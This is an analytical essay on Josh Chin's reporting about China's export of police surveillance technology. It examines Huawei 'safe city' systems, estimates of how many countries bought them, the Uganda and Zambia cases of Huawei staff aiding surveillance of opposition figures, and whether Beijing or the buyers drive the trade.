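# Josh Chin on the export of China's surveillance model

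## What Chin says China is exporting

Chinese companies sell police surveillance systems to governments in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America, often with help from Chinese diplomats and loans from Chinese banks. Josh Chin, a reporter for *The Wall Street Journal*, says China is selling parts of its system and that no buyer could put together the whole. He thinks the common view in Washington, that the Communist Party is using this trade to spread its own form of rule, is mostly mistaken. He sees a narrower political aim, which is to make it acceptable for any government to use such tools as it likes.

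Chin came to the subject through business news. In 2017 his colleague Liza Lin, who covered start-ups for the *Journal*, noticed how much money was flowing to SenseTime, a Chinese maker of facial recognition software, and the company invited the two reporters to its showroom. There they learned that police forces across China were buying the software, as they told Barboza in *Josh Chin & Liza Lin on How China Developed its ‘All-Seeing’ Surveillance State* (2022). The series of articles that followed took Chin to Xinjiang, the north-western region where the state was tracking the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, and interning those it judged a threat. The series won a Gerald Loeb Award, an American prize for business journalism, in 2018. Early in 2020 China expelled Chin and two colleagues. The government had been attacking the *Journal* over the headline of an opinion column, and Chin said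 in Gaslit Nation's *Chinese Surveillance* (2023) that the news staff had no part in it. He and Lin finished their book, *Surveillance State* (2022), outside the country. They divided the work, and Chin confirmed in The China Project's *The age of state surveillance* that he reported the chapter on Uganda, the book's one detailed example of an export.

### How a safe city system works

The main product in this trade is a system that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company and the largest supplier, sells under the name "safe city". It starts with cameras on streets, in stations and at junctions. Older security cameras could only record to a server. Lin told Barboza that internet-connected cameras share a network, which allows software to examine the pictures they send.

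The software first finds the people and vehicles in the frame and labels them. On the wall-sized screen in SenseTime's showroom, every passer-by and car had a box around it with a tag such as "red shirt" or "green Toyota". Facial recognition matches a face to a stored photograph. In Chinese cities, Chin and Lin told Tiezzi in *Josh Chin and Liza Lin on China’s Domestic Surveillance* (2023), some cameras check faces against a police blacklist, and officers can watch the footage from a control centre. Cameras can check number plates in much the same way. In 2017, two police cars boxed in Chin's rental car on a country road in Xinjiang. Chin recalled in Democracy Paradox's *Josh Chin on China’s Surveillance State* that an officer told him a camera had detected the plate and sent an alert.

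A safe city system differs from a large set of cameras in the platform behind it. Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China’s Global Surveillance Exports*, describes software that gathers and analyses data from many sources at once, including criminal records, other government databases, networked cameras and recognition programs. Greitens is a political scientist at the University of Texas, and Chin relies on her work for his figures. In a description on the Smart Cities World Forums site, Huawei also advertised using the pooled data to analyse suspects' behaviour, movements and social relationships.

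The platform feeds one or more command centres, where officials watch the results and send out patrols or ambulances. One of Greitens's examples, an agreement China and the Philippines signed in November 2018, provided for 12,000 cameras and a centre linking the national police, the emergency line, the fire service and the prisons. Several companies, sometimes both Chinese and Western, may supply different layers of one project. Some contracts include technical advice as well as equipment.

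### How many governments have bought one

Chin usually puts the size of the trade at 80 countries, a figure he credits to Greitens. Her team searched corporate, government and press reports in English, French, Spanish and Chinese, and found at least 80 countries that had adopted Chinese policing and public security platforms since 2008. Chin dates the figure to 2020, the year of her paper, but the data are as of late 2019, according to the Asia Policy Program's *Sheena Greitens Contributes to Wilson Center Report on The Rise of China* (2021). A country counted if even one of its cities had adopted a platform, but not if it had only bought Chinese cameras. The total is cumulative, so it doesn't show how many systems were still running. The list includes France, Germany, Laos and Saudi Arabia.

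Chinese companies give larger numbers. Huawei's annual report for 2018, which Greitens quotes, put its safe city business at more than 700 cities in over 100 countries and regions. About a year earlier, in publicity for a 2017 conference, Huawei had advertised more than 200 cities in over 80 countries. Greitens points out that such companies have reason to exaggerate, and she thinks the true total lies between their figures and the much lower ones of outside researchers. In an October 2022 interview titled *Surveillance State*, Chin told Mercy Kuo that he and Lin had been unable to verify the companies' claims.

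He had grounds for caution. *Watching Huawei's Safe Cities*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found 73 agreements in 52 countries. CSIS also checked Huawei's claim that crime fell 46 per cent in 2015 in the Kenyan areas its systems covered. Kenya's police had recorded a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. The Carnegie Endowment counted more than 60 countries, according to The Japan Times (2019), but it included Chinese AI surveillance technology generally, whereas Greitens counted only police platforms.

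The closest newer figure is a count of diplomatic agreements. The University of Texas's Strauss Center, which published *China's Authoritarian Exports* in 2025, reported in June 2026 that China had signed at least 205 police and security cooperation agreements with more than 74 countries since 2006. Greitens contributed to that count too, but it can't update her earlier figure of 80 because these agreements need not involve any equipment.

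### Cheap equipment, with lessons

Chin's first explanation for the spread is price. He told Kuo that watching large numbers of people used to mean paying many others to sit at expensive machines, and that Chinese manufacturers brought the cost down as they had with drones and telecoms gear. He and Lin said in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Josh Chin and Liza Lin* (2022) that only the richest governments could once afford high-definition camera networks with facial recognition, and that almost any government now can, often on favourable terms from a Chinese bank. Under the Philippine agreement, the state lender China Eximbank was to provide 19.11 billion of the project's 20.31 billion pesos, or about 94 per cent.

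Lin gives a commercial reason for the sellers' eagerness. She told The China Project that China already has more than 400 million cameras, so manufacturers such as Hikvision and Dahua will need foreign customers once demand at home levels off. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, an economics paper, finds that China is substantially more likely than other countries to export surveillance AI, and that its lead is larger in surveillance AI exports than in other frontier technologies. This fits Chin's point about price but doesn't prove it, since a country can also lead on quality or salesmanship.

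Chin gives salesmanship much of the credit. He told Darren Byler, in the interview *Surveillance State*, that nothing in the Chinese technology itself made it better for crushing an opposition, and that China stood out for the way it sold the technology. In September 2022 he called the Chinese government "a sort of auxiliary salesman" for companies like Huawei. In March 2023 he told Democracy Paradox that China regularly brings foreign police to the Ministry of Public Security, off Tiananmen Square, and shows them how the systems work. China teaches buyers its approach to surveillance as well as selling them the hardware.

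Chin sometimes sounds too certain that this routine is widespread. He and Lin told China Leadership Monitor that the pattern "repeats itself in other countries", but the case they document is Uganda's. He told Kuo only that China offers training "in some cases".

Chinese police training is widespread. In September 2024 China's minister of public security promised courses for 3,000 foreign officers over the following year, according to Greitens (2025) in *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration*, her testimony to a US congressional commission. The Strauss Center reported in October 2026 that Chinese builders had also put up police training facilities in at least four countries: Nepal, Costa Rica, Samoa and Uzbekistan. Much of this teaching has no visible link to a sale. Greitens lists, for example, a course on emergency response for Iranian officials and one on railway safety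 for Russian police. A course in digital forensics comes closer to Chin's pattern. Meiya Pico, a Chinese technology company, reportedly arranged it, and the company's materials describe the teaching as "instructed by the Ministry of Public Security".

### Why no buyer gets the whole system

Chin argues that the customer does not end up with a copy of China, even with lessons. He defines a surveillance state strictly, and a capital city with cameras and a command centre falls well short of his definition. In CBS News' *China's buildup of the surveillance state*, an interview from soon after the Chinese protests of late 2022, he described a state in which governing is "really indivisible from advanced surveillance technologies".

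In December 2022, Chin and Lin named two requirements for copying the model: a large body of fairly well-trained people to run the system, and a great deal of well-organised data, above all a central identity database. China's database holds the name, age, address and biometric photograph of every adult, which is more than the United States has. Facial recognition software needs such a database because it can identify only people whose photographs are already on file. In March 2023, Chin added money, good technology and a huge population that generates data all day. He told Byler that there might be no other country able to copy the model.

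China itself has trouble running its surveillance system. Agencies guard their data from one another, and when the central government forces them to share, their systems are often incompatible. Chin and Lin told Tiezzi that engineers call these isolated systems "data islands". Guards fall asleep at checkpoints. Several state media stories about facial recognition reuniting lost children with their parents were exaggerated or invented. A state with a small budget and patchy records will struggle more than China to join its records together.

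Some of the reporters' own evidence suggests that surveillance may come to need fewer people. In Hangzhou, a rich city in eastern China, street patrols had noted 2,600 possible violations, such as litter and unlicensed vending, in six months. Over the same period, an AI camera system flagged 19,000. The local commander said he kept the people who watched the screens mainly because he would have felt bad about firing them. Chin and Lin answer that AI has shifted the labour more than it has removed it, since people still have to collect, label and enter the data. That was a fair description in 2022, but it is less reliable as a forecast, because each task that software takes over slightly reduces the need for a large bureaucracy.

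A ruler may also not need the whole model. Chin told Byler that Uganda's use of its system was much messier than China's, but that it helped keep the president in power, and for Beijing "that's probably all that matters".

### The freedom to use it

China is exporting surveillance technology along with an argument that governments should be free to use it however they want, Chin told Gaslit Nation in August 2023. He said it was "not exactly true" that China wants to make "a lot of little mini Chinas", as many people assume. That March, he had described the effort to Democracy Paradox as an attempt to alter norms, meaning shared expectations about what governments may do. He told CBS News that the norm under attack is the Western expectation that states should restrain their power and protect individuals from this sort of intrusion.

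Chin's model for the argument is internet sovereignty, the principle that each government should decide how the internet runs inside its borders. China was among the first countries to hold this position, while the United States promoted an open network that many parties help run. Under internet sovereignty, a government may choose whether and how to censor. Chin attributes the same position on facial recognition to Beijing. He considers it hard to argue against because it demands nothing of other governments and appeals to most of them, especially authoritarian ones. Parts of China's internet control system have also become commercial products. *China’s Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Vanderbilt Institute of National Security, 2026) analyses a leak from Geedge Networks, a company that makes a commercial version of the Great Firewall, the filtering system behind Chinese internet censorship.

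The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss had already written in *Foreign Affairs* that China was making the world "safe for autocracy". In her account, China tolerates autocratic regimes abroad and wants its own to be tolerated, but doesn't need every country to become one. When The China Project asked Chin about this in 2022, he said her argument "holds a lot of water", in the sense that China wants it to be acceptable for authoritarian governments to exert control with these tools. He was not persuaded that China plans to remake the world order, though he could see how someone might infer this from Chinese leader Xi Jinping's talk of contributing new forms of governance to humanity. His reason was how the Chinese behave as sellers. They offer an example and a tutorial, but "they don't really care how governments use the systems". Lin would not commit herself on Weiss's thesis. She said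 that state media present foreign sales to Chinese citizens as proof that the country's innovation has gone global, which helps the party justify its system at home.

Chin infers China's aim largely from the way it sells surveillance technology, so the public proposals of Chinese leaders are a useful check. He and Lin cite Xi's proposal to the G20 summit in November 2020 that the rest of the world adopt China's digital health certificates. Inside China, these "health codes" tracked people's movements by phone and rated each person's risk of being infected. China was then reporting fewer than 87,000 Covid-19 cases in total, while the United States was approaching 12 million. Xi was presenting mass tracking as a normal instrument of government. His proposal fits the rest of Chin's thesis less well, because recommending a Chinese method to everybody is closer to exporting a model than to defending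 each government's right to choose.

Chinese statements on artificial intelligence fit Chin's account better. In his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Xi called for respect for other countries' sovereignty and strict obedience to their laws. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, traces the same language through later documents. China's action plan of July 2025 supports developing countries in pursuing AI "in line with their national conditions". It mentions privacy and data security but omits freedom of expression and access to information. In the same month, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes China, said that digital sovereignty and the right to development were the key to governing AI. Wang interprets these statements as a sustained effort to make state-centred governance seem normal, and compares this to China's internet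 policy, as Chin had done three years earlier.

The parallel has limits. These documents concern AI in general, and the passages Wang quotes do not mention cameras or police. Diplomats also routinely invoke sovereignty. China is not alone in avoiding outside commitments, either. Both China and the United States stayed out of a joint declaration on military AI in early 2026.

Security diplomacy provides evidence more directly related to policing. In December 2023, China and Vietnam agreed to strengthen security and intelligence cooperation to protect "regime security". The dangers they named included "color revolutions", popular uprisings like those that toppled several post-Soviet governments. Greitens, who cites the agreement in her testimony, has also studied China's training of foreign police. According to the Strauss Center's *Chestnut Greitens Releases Report on China’s Foreign Policy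 Training*, she finds in the training an attempt to reframe what security is and who is good at providing it. The Atlantic Council's *China’s Surveillance Ecosystem & the Global Spread of Its Tools* (2022) describes large Chinese firms and the state pushing together to change norms on the use of public security technology.

Greitens reached a conclusion very close to Chin's in 2025. She told the commission that China will export "the tools of authoritarianism" where that brings it an advantage, but will not impose a single model where doing so is unnecessary or counterproductive. She is firmer than Chin about the motive. In her view, the party's security work abroad is meant to keep it in power at home, and that purpose also limits how far it will go to change other governments.

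## The cases he reported in Uganda and Zambia

The Ugandan sale is the only one Chin has followed from first gift to finished system. He reported it in August 2019 with two *Journal* colleagues, Joe Parkinson and Nicholas Bariyo, in an article that also covered Zambia (Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin, 2019). He has since retold the story in interviews, where some of the dates have changed. The article gives a fuller account than the interviews, and Ugandan records from the time mostly support its chronology.

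### How Huawei won the contract

Huawei had been in Uganda since the early 2000s and won its first large government contract there in 2007. In July 2014, President Yoweri Museveni accepted a gift from the company at State House in Entebbe. New Vision's *KCCA receives multi-media tracking system* (2014) valued the gift at $750,000 and said it was for Kampala's city authority. Parkinson and colleagues describe it as 20 surveillance cameras. Chin called it a "starter kit" when he spoke to The China Project, but dated it to 2015, the year Huawei signed a deal to become the government's sole partner for information and communications.

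Chin says Museveni sought a larger system because he felt threatened by Bobi Wine, a singer popular with young people. The dates make this doubtful. Wine, whose legal name is Robert Kyagulanyi, entered Parliament in 2017, but Museveni signed the contract before the concerts of July and August 2018, where Wine drew tens of thousands of people and called on him to step down. The 2019 article describes a more likely trigger, the protests in spring 2017 against Museveni's move to abolish the age limit for presidents. During those protests, he told his police chief, Kale Kayihura, to ask the Chinese government for help with digital surveillance. In public, Museveni talked about crime. After several assassinations, he told Parliament in June 2018, "They can escape now but they will not escape the cameras" (Taremwa 2018).

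By May 2017 the Ugandan police had sent dozens of officers to Beijing for technical training. Senior Huawei employees travelled with them, as did Chu Maoming, a senior official at the Chinese embassy in Kampala. Chu accompanied them to the Ministry of Public Security, where the Ugandans saw what Chinese police could do with their systems. After three days the group flew to Shenzhen, Huawei's home city, where Chu sat in on meetings as executives described surveillance systems the company had built around the world. This account comes from Ugandan officials who were present. China's Foreign Ministry did not address Chu's role, but said that it arranges visits, including to companies, according to a delegation's wishes, and that this is common practice everywhere.

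In Chin's later versions the ambassador arranges the trip, and the two sides sign "very shortly after that". He told Barboza that the trip took place in 2018. If the article's date is right, a full year passed between the visit and the signature. During that year, in September 2017, Ugandan security officials went to Algiers to study a system that Huawei executives had recommended. Algeria's ageing president was also facing opposition, and one of the officials told the reporters that they had discussed "hacking individuals in the opposition who can threaten national security". The two countries' forces wrote a classified report praising what they called Huawei's video surveillance system, and Kayihura signed an agreement for Algerians to advise on Uganda's system. Huawei says it never sold a safe city system in Algeria. The embassy clearly helped to sell the Ugandan system, but the visit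 to Beijing was one stage in a long sales effort and may not have been decisive.

There is also some doubt about whom Huawei beat. Chin told Byler that its competitor was Genetec, a Canadian firm, but the 2019 article describes a classified bidding process "involving two Chinese companies". Genetec may have dropped out before the last round, though that is a guess. Chin credits Huawei's success to the way China sells. A win over a Canadian rival would be better evidence for this than a win over another Chinese bidder, which could presumably also have called on the embassy. The secrecy of the process makes it hard to establish who the competitor was. Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda* could not even determine whether the police had followed legal procurement procedures.

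Museveni signed the $126 million contract in May 2018. Uganda paid $16.3 million up front and financed most of the rest with a $104 million loan from Standard Chartered, a British bank. The sale therefore lacked a cheap loan from a Chinese bank, one of the attractions Chin and Lin usually mention. In the debate recorded by the Parliament of Uganda (2019), a junior finance minister explained that development lenders would not support a project of this nature and that "EXIM Bank also focuses more on infrastructure". The committee that examined the loan found it expensive and reported that its members had not seen all the documents because most of the project was classified. It still recommended approval, citing rising crime.

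Chin and Lin told China Leadership Monitor that the police bought the system in 2019. The date probably reflects Parliament's approval of the loan that year. Huawei had started work in July 2018. The government's loan request that September, described in Parliament of Uganda's *Gov’t to borrow US$104 million for cameras* (2018), already named Huawei as the contractor. By late April 2019 the company had installed 1,756 of the 3,233 cameras planned for Kampala and its surroundings, and 1,310 were working. The junior interior minister told MPs that Huawei had slowed down because the government was behind on its payments.

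Huawei also placed staff at the police headquarters to troubleshoot, according to Chin and Lin. Ugandan security officials told the *Journal* that technicians on loan from Shenzhen also taught officers in the country's first cyber unit, which opened in November 2018, to monitor the internet, partly with other companies' tools. "They teach us to use spyware against security threats and political enemies," one official said.

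### The break-in to Bobi Wine's messages

Wine had gone to the United States for medical treatment after being arrested and badly beaten. In early December 2018, after his return, officers in the new unit monitoring his phone calls heard him apparently arranging for opposition politicians to speak at his concerts. They could not make out the details because he and his team used coded street slang. A senior police commander then passed on a presidential order to get into Wine's encrypted messages and calls, including on WhatsApp and Skype.

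WhatsApp encrypts messages between phones, so an eavesdropper on the network sees only scrambled text. Spyware gets into one of the phones, where the messages are readable. The six-man team had such a program and tried for days to make it work. According to the officials, they then asked the Huawei technicians in their offices for help, and the technicians got in within two days. In a WhatsApp group named after Wine's band, the police found a list of 11 lawmakers whom he planned to bring on stage unannounced. Hundreds of officers raided the venue, his beach club, and arrested Wine and dozens of others. "They knew everything about the event and the speakers," Wine said.

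The reporters spoke to more than a dozen senior security officials who worked with Huawei in African countries, and to diplomats, cyber-defence officials and opposition activists. They also read classified police documents and papers from parliamentary committees. Internal police documents named the Huawei engineers, and one official showed the reporters screenshots of the group's chats.

The screenshots are good evidence that the police had Wine's messages, but they cannot show who obtained them. The article relies mainly on unnamed officials for that, and it does not make clear whether the documents naming the engineers also describe the break-in. Still, these officials worked inside the operation and had no obvious reason to credit foreigners with their own success. One said they could not have succeeded without the technicians' skills.

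The reporters wrote that they found no evidence of spying by or for Beijing in Africa. They also did not find that Huawei executives in China knew of, directed or approved the operations, or that anything particular about the technology in Huawei's network made the operations possible. *Kaieteur News*, a Guyanese newspaper, kept all three caveats when it reprinted a shorter version of the Wall Street Journal (2019) text.

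### The Zambian bloggers

The Zambian operation, in April 2019, targeted the people who ran Koswe ("The Rat"), a news site that had repeatedly criticised President Edgar Lungu. Lungu's office ordered action against such sites, and Zambian intelligence officers said his press secretary, Amos Chanda, called the head of a police cyber squad and a senior Huawei technician for help. Chanda told the *Journal* he had "no recollection of the events or meetings".

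The squad worked from a new data centre at Zicta, the telecoms regulator, where two officials said about half of the 40 staff were Huawei employees. The officials said Huawei staff got into the bloggers' Facebook pages, found their phone numbers there, and located the phones with spyware from another company. On 18 April two Huawei technicians opened their laptops in Chanda's office and showed the phones moving on a map that also marked Huawei's antennas. Over the next few days Huawei staff at the data centre stayed in contact with police in the field, who arrested the bloggers around Solwezi, a copper-mining town in the north-west. The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* gives the number of bloggers as four.

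Part of this account comes from a named source. In April, about four months before the *Journal* published, Zambia's ruling party, the Patriotic Front, announced the arrests on its Facebook page and credited "Chinese experts at Huawei" with helping to trace the bloggers. Antonio Mwanza, a party spokesman, later described the arrangement to the reporters as routine. "Whenever we want to track down perpetrators of fake news, we ask Zicta," he said, adding that Zicta worked with Huawei.

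The statements from the Patriotic Front and Mwanza make it hard to doubt that Huawei employees helped to find the bloggers. A ruling party may exaggerate its reach to frighten its critics, but the party made its announcement before there was any scandal to respond to, and Mwanza seems to have seen no reason to hide the help. The statements don't confirm that Huawei staff broke into Facebook pages or used spyware. For those details, the article again relies on unnamed officials. Later accounts don't make this distinction. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2020* (2020), for example, reports as fact that the Zambian government relied on Huawei to access the bloggers' phones and Facebook pages.

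### What the denials cover

Huawei rejected the whole article, saying an internal investigation had found that neither the company nor its employees had done any of the things alleged, and that "we have neither the contracts, nor the capabilities, to do so". It also said it had never done business with Zambia's cyber squad. That may be true, since its customer was the regulator, and Zambia's communications minister confirmed on the record that Huawei had set up the data centre complex at Zicta. But the lack of a contract with the squad is weak evidence about what Huawei employees did in the same building, and the Patriotic Front's own announcement contradicts Huawei's blanket denial.

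Zambia's government spokeswoman, Dora Siliya, called the article "malicious" in a Twitter post quoted in SecurityWeek's *Uganda, Zambia Deny Huawei Helped Spy on Political Opponents*. Her position is hard to reconcile with what the ruling party had already told the public.

The Ugandan government's account changed after the article was published. Before publication, a government spokesman confirmed that Huawei technicians were working with the police and intelligence agencies, but would not discuss the interception of messages. He said Wine was not important enough to justify heightened surveillance. Afterwards, a presidential spokesman told AFP that it was "totally false" to claim Huawei had helped Uganda spy on its opponents. A police spokesman issued a narrower denial, telling BusinessDay that the force was not using Huawei's technology to monitor opposition figures. This does not contradict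 the article's main charge, because the spyware in the Wine case was not Huawei's. The Chinese embassy in Kampala called the report "PURE FAKE NEWS".

However, the article also reports that, according to Ugandan officials, Huawei's representatives stopped attending technical briefings after the *Journal* sent the company questions. Huawei may simply have been cautious, but its staff must have attended such briefings until then.

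### Spyware and service

The article describes Huawei's AI cameras in Uganda, but they had no part in the operation against Wine. Huawei was still installing them in December 2018, and the main command centre was not due to open until the following November. The police used wiretaps, a spyware program and the skill of Huawei technicians. Those who tracked the Zambian bloggers used Facebook pages, phone numbers and location data. People often remember the story as one about AI cameras, however. Six months after it appeared, an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2020) cited the *Journal*'s reporting on Huawei technicians installing advanced facial recognition cameras with Ugandan security forces.

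The Ugandan spyware arrived in early 2017, before the Huawei project got under way. Officials said it was modelled on Pegasus, a program from the Israeli company NSO Group, and that five Israeli government technicians had come to give lessons. The *Journal* had to correct its first version, which wrongly implied that the program was Pegasus itself. Chin later told Byler simply that it came from an Israeli firm. The Ugandans had learned to use it to read emails and texts, but not encrypted messages, and one official called the Israeli training "not very sophisticated like what we got from the Chinese". Uganda had earlier bought FinFisher, spyware from an Anglo-German company, and around the 2016 election its agents put it into the Wi-Fi networks of several Kampala hotels.

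This fits Chin's view that China stands out more for how it sells than for its technology. If the officials' account is right, Uganda already had a suitable tool from another country, and Huawei supplied people who could make it work, which Chin calls "no-holds-barred customer service". The case provides almost no evidence about Chinese AI.

Chin also told Byler, correctly, that the hacking help came after Huawei had won the bid. The contract was signed in May 2018 and the break-in happened that December. This order looks impossible if the purchase is dated to 2019. It is less certain whether the help was part of what Uganda had paid for. The loan request lists command centres, cameras and communication platforms, but does not mention breaking into phones. The technicians may have been doing a favour for colleagues in the same office.

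The evidence for the Chinese state's role is separate. An embassy official accompanied the police to Beijing and Shenzhen in 2017, which supports Chin's description of diplomats as salesmen. Nobody has connected the embassy, or Huawei's head office, to the break-in a year and a half later. In both African cases, Huawei staff based in a government cyber unit used another company's spyware against the president's critics. But there are only two cases, and African Arguments' *Insiders Insight* (2019) was right to call them unconnected.

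The Ugandan commentator Angelo Izama criticised the article's focus, writing that where Uganda gets its tools is "neither here nor there". He was more worried about the legality of the surveillance, and about the huge store of biometric, financial and communications data the government already held, than about the monitoring of Wine. Chin could accept much of this, since he also thinks Uganda could have bought its technology elsewhere. But he would have to answer that training and technical help change what a government can do with its data. His best example is the week in which the Ugandan team failed and the technicians succeeded.

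Friedemann's *Book review of “Surveillance State”* quotes Chin and Lin's account of security forces later using the cameras' facial recognition and number-plate readers to find protesters during a deadly crackdown. Sanyu FM's *Museveni Orders Probe In CCTV Payment Scandal* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the president ordered an investigation after his outgoing interior minister told him of corruption in the maintenance of the cameras.

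## Whether Beijing or the buyers drive the trade

Researchers sort the causes of the trade into push (selling and promotion by Chinese companies and officials) and pull (demand from the buying government). When The China Project asked Chin which it was, he said, "It is push, it is pull." Pressure on Chinese companies and banks might slow the trade if Beijing drives it. If the buyers do, Greitens argues, a uniform American warning about China will not be enough, because the people who decide are often city or regional officials with a crime problem to solve.

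### The case for push

Chinese diplomats accompanied one group of Ugandan police, and senior African security officials told Parkinson and colleagues that Chinese officials had also helped Huawei win business on the continent by attending meetings and escorting intelligence officers to the company's headquarters. In Zambia, the $440 million first phase of the national digital programme started in 2015, after President Lungu travelled to Beijing to meet Xi Jinping. China Eximbank paid for most of that phase.

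Chinese state money also lowers the price. Bulelani Jili notes in *The Spread of Chinese Surveillance Tools in Africa* that Huawei undercut the Western companies still working in Africa by 20 to 30 per cent, and that the China Development Bank had opened a $10 billion credit line for Huawei's customers as early as 2004. CSIS's *China’s Smart Cities in Africa* puts the usual discount at 30 to 40 per cent and attributes it to state financial support.

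The lender can also decide who gets the work. China Eximbank lent Kenya $71 million to extend high-speed internet to 36 districts, on condition that Huawei built the network. Iginio Gagliardone (2020), in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, describes such tied lending as common Chinese practice. The practice extends to cameras. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives the example of a $250 million Eximbank loan that a government might have to spend on Hikvision cameras and a command centre from Huawei or its Chinese rival ZTE.

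Some observers think the trade serves a political programme. In August 2019 the *Journal* described its findings from Uganda and Zambia to Steven Feldstein, a former Africa specialist at the US State Department who tracks digital surveillance. He said the big question had been whether Chinese companies were only after money or were "pushing a specific kind of surveillance agenda", and that the findings suggested the latter. Adrian Shahbaz of Freedom House argued similarly in DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019) that the Chinese authorities were selling local politicians a vision of a rich and stable state that does not have to share power with its citizens.

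Feldstein's conclusion went further than the evidence. Huawei technicians who help the police read a politician's messages may just be keeping an important customer happy, and the *Journal* found no sign that executives in China knew about the help. The two motives Lin describes, the companies' need for foreign buyers and the party's need for successes to show at home, would also explain why Beijing helps with sales. Neither motive requires Beijing to care what a buyer does with the cameras. A sale to a democracy would impress the audience at home at least as much as a sale to Museveni.

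Within a year, Feldstein had qualified his account. In the full title of *When It Comes to Digital Authoritarianism, China is a Challenge*, Feldstein (2020) added that it was not the only one. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that May, Feldstein (2020) still held that an "authoritarian mindset" accompanied Chinese exports and implicitly encouraged repressive use. But he also told the commission that Chinese firms often faced stiff competition from companies based in democracies, and that it would be inaccurate to hold China responsible for digital repression in Ethiopia, one of China's closest partners in Africa.

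### The case for pull

China's government attributes the trade to demand from buyers. Its Foreign Ministry told the *Journal* that some African countries had "enthusiastically built 'safe cities'" to improve people's lives and the business climate. The ministry has an obvious interest in promoting this account, but several independent researchers accept much of it.

Greitens tested both explanations against her data on which countries had adopted Chinese police platforms. Countries with high crime rates were more likely than others to have one, which points to demand from buyers, but so were countries of strategic importance to China, which points to a push from Beijing. How democratic a country was made little difference. Officials in Kenya, Ecuador and Myanmar told the public that the systems would control crime and attract investment, and the Philippine agreement set targets of cutting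 crime by 15 per cent and improving response times by 25 per cent. Huawei adjusts its pitch to local concerns, stressing extremism in the Middle East, crime in Latin America, and data management and the environment in Europe.

These patterns are good evidence that Beijing's strategy alone cannot explain the trade, but weaker evidence of what any particular government wanted. A president who fears the opposition will still talk about crime when asking parliament for money, and a country with a high murder rate can also have a ruler who wants to watch his critics.

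Jili bases his argument on a comparison of Ethiopia and Kenya drawn from existing research. In the 1990s, Ethiopia's government rejected privately owned internet providers and kept control of the network. Kenya passed a law in 1998 to break up its state telecoms monopoly and let local and foreign companies compete. Chinese companies later worked in both countries, with Chinese state loans, and adapted to each arrangement. In 2006 ZTE agreed to rebuild Ethiopia's network for the state operator, with a $1.5 billion loan. In Kenya, Huawei, ZTE and a French company, Sagem, each took a different region of the national fibre network.

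The Ethiopians also showed they could manage their supplier. They were unhappy with ZTE's work, so they held a public tender for the next expansion and brought in Huawei, and the two Chinese rivals had to split a job worth $1.6 billion. Jili concludes that China engages on whatever terms the host offers and is not exporting a fixed model of digital government. His evidence is strongest on who owns and builds networks. It is weaker on policing, where a Chinese company could respect a country's market rules and still teach its police Chinese methods.

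Gagliardone thinks much of the alarm rests on untested assumptions. One is that China must be spreading its own system through aid, as Western donors did with theirs. He checked this against loan records collected at Johns Hopkins University. Chinese official lenders put about $6.8 billion into African communications between 2000 and 2016, but only 27 countries received any of it, and Ethiopia received almost half. The annual total rose above $2 billion in 2006 and 2013, when large projects began, and then fell back. A campaign to remake the continent's internet would presumably have spread the money more widely and steadily. In his reading, African governments could mostly choose what to use Chinese goodwill for, and some chose telecoms.

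He also questions the assumption that Chinese companies, even privately owned ones, will promote their government's interests. Gagliardone noticed, as other writers had not, that Chinese officials consistently avoided publicly presenting China as a model, while Huawei and ZTE advertised Chinese cities as proof that their systems worked. ZTE's sales slides, for instance, listed the benefits its technology had brought to Yinchuan, a city in north-western China.

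Officials may act differently in private. The Ugandan police saw a demonstration inside the Ministry of Public Security, which no study of public statements would have picked up. In *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, a rapid review of the literature, Hicks (2022) found no reports of the Chinese state pressing developing countries to adopt surveillance technology, and a few accounts of officials who said they had felt no pressure to buy Chinese. This finding has a similar problem, because a gift of cameras, a guided tour and a cheap loan are all ways to push the technology, but none would feel like pressure to the recipient.

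The argument that buyers drive the trade also depends partly on Beijing's role. According to DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), African leaders buy surveillance technology for public security, and they choose Chinese products, despite fears of hidden access points, because these are available and affordable. The demand for security comes from the buyers, but the low prices and easy credit come at least partly from the Chinese state.

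### Uganda's reasons for buying

In Uganda, the police justified the cameras by pointing to crime, above all the murder of Andrew Felix Kaweesi, the force's spokesman and one of its most senior officers. Gunmen shot him dead outside Kampala in March 2017, and Museveni responded by calling for cameras in the main towns and along the highways. Chin, however, told The China Project that Museveni wanted a system that would "help exert more political control".

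The timing fits both explanations, since Museveni's order to seek Chinese help came during the protests of spring 2017, within months of Kaweesi's death. Cameras bought to catch assassins can follow protesters just as well, and the government had reason to want them for both purposes. But the political motive is hard to dismiss, because the officials who described it to the *Journal* were among those carrying out the policy. They had gone to Algiers and discussed hacking opposition members, which has little to do with street crime.

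Museveni was also interested in watching his opponents before Huawei began its sales effort. Around 2012, according to Parkinson and colleagues, he began to see the internet as a political risk and asked his intelligence agencies for better tools to monitor it. Huawei's gift of 20 cameras came two years later. The first tools his agents are known to have used came from an Anglo-German company. Cheap Chinese credit cannot explain the purchase either, since Uganda borrowed most of the money from a British bank at a price its parliament found high.

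So the demand came first in Uganda. Huawei and the embassy influenced who would meet it, and probably how ambitious the system became, because the police saw the Chinese and Algerian systems before settling on their own. Chin's answer allows for this, since he names the "incredible profit motive" of companies like Huawei, Beijing's wish to have these systems in the world, and Museveni's fear of losing power. But he does not rank these motives, and "both" is a less useful answer for other countries, where the balance may be quite different.

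### Could they have bought it elsewhere?

Chin says that a Canadian company also bid in Uganda, and he thinks the government could have found its technology elsewhere. China is not the only seller, but it is harder to tell whether governments would have ended up with much the same systems if Chinese companies had not sold abroad.

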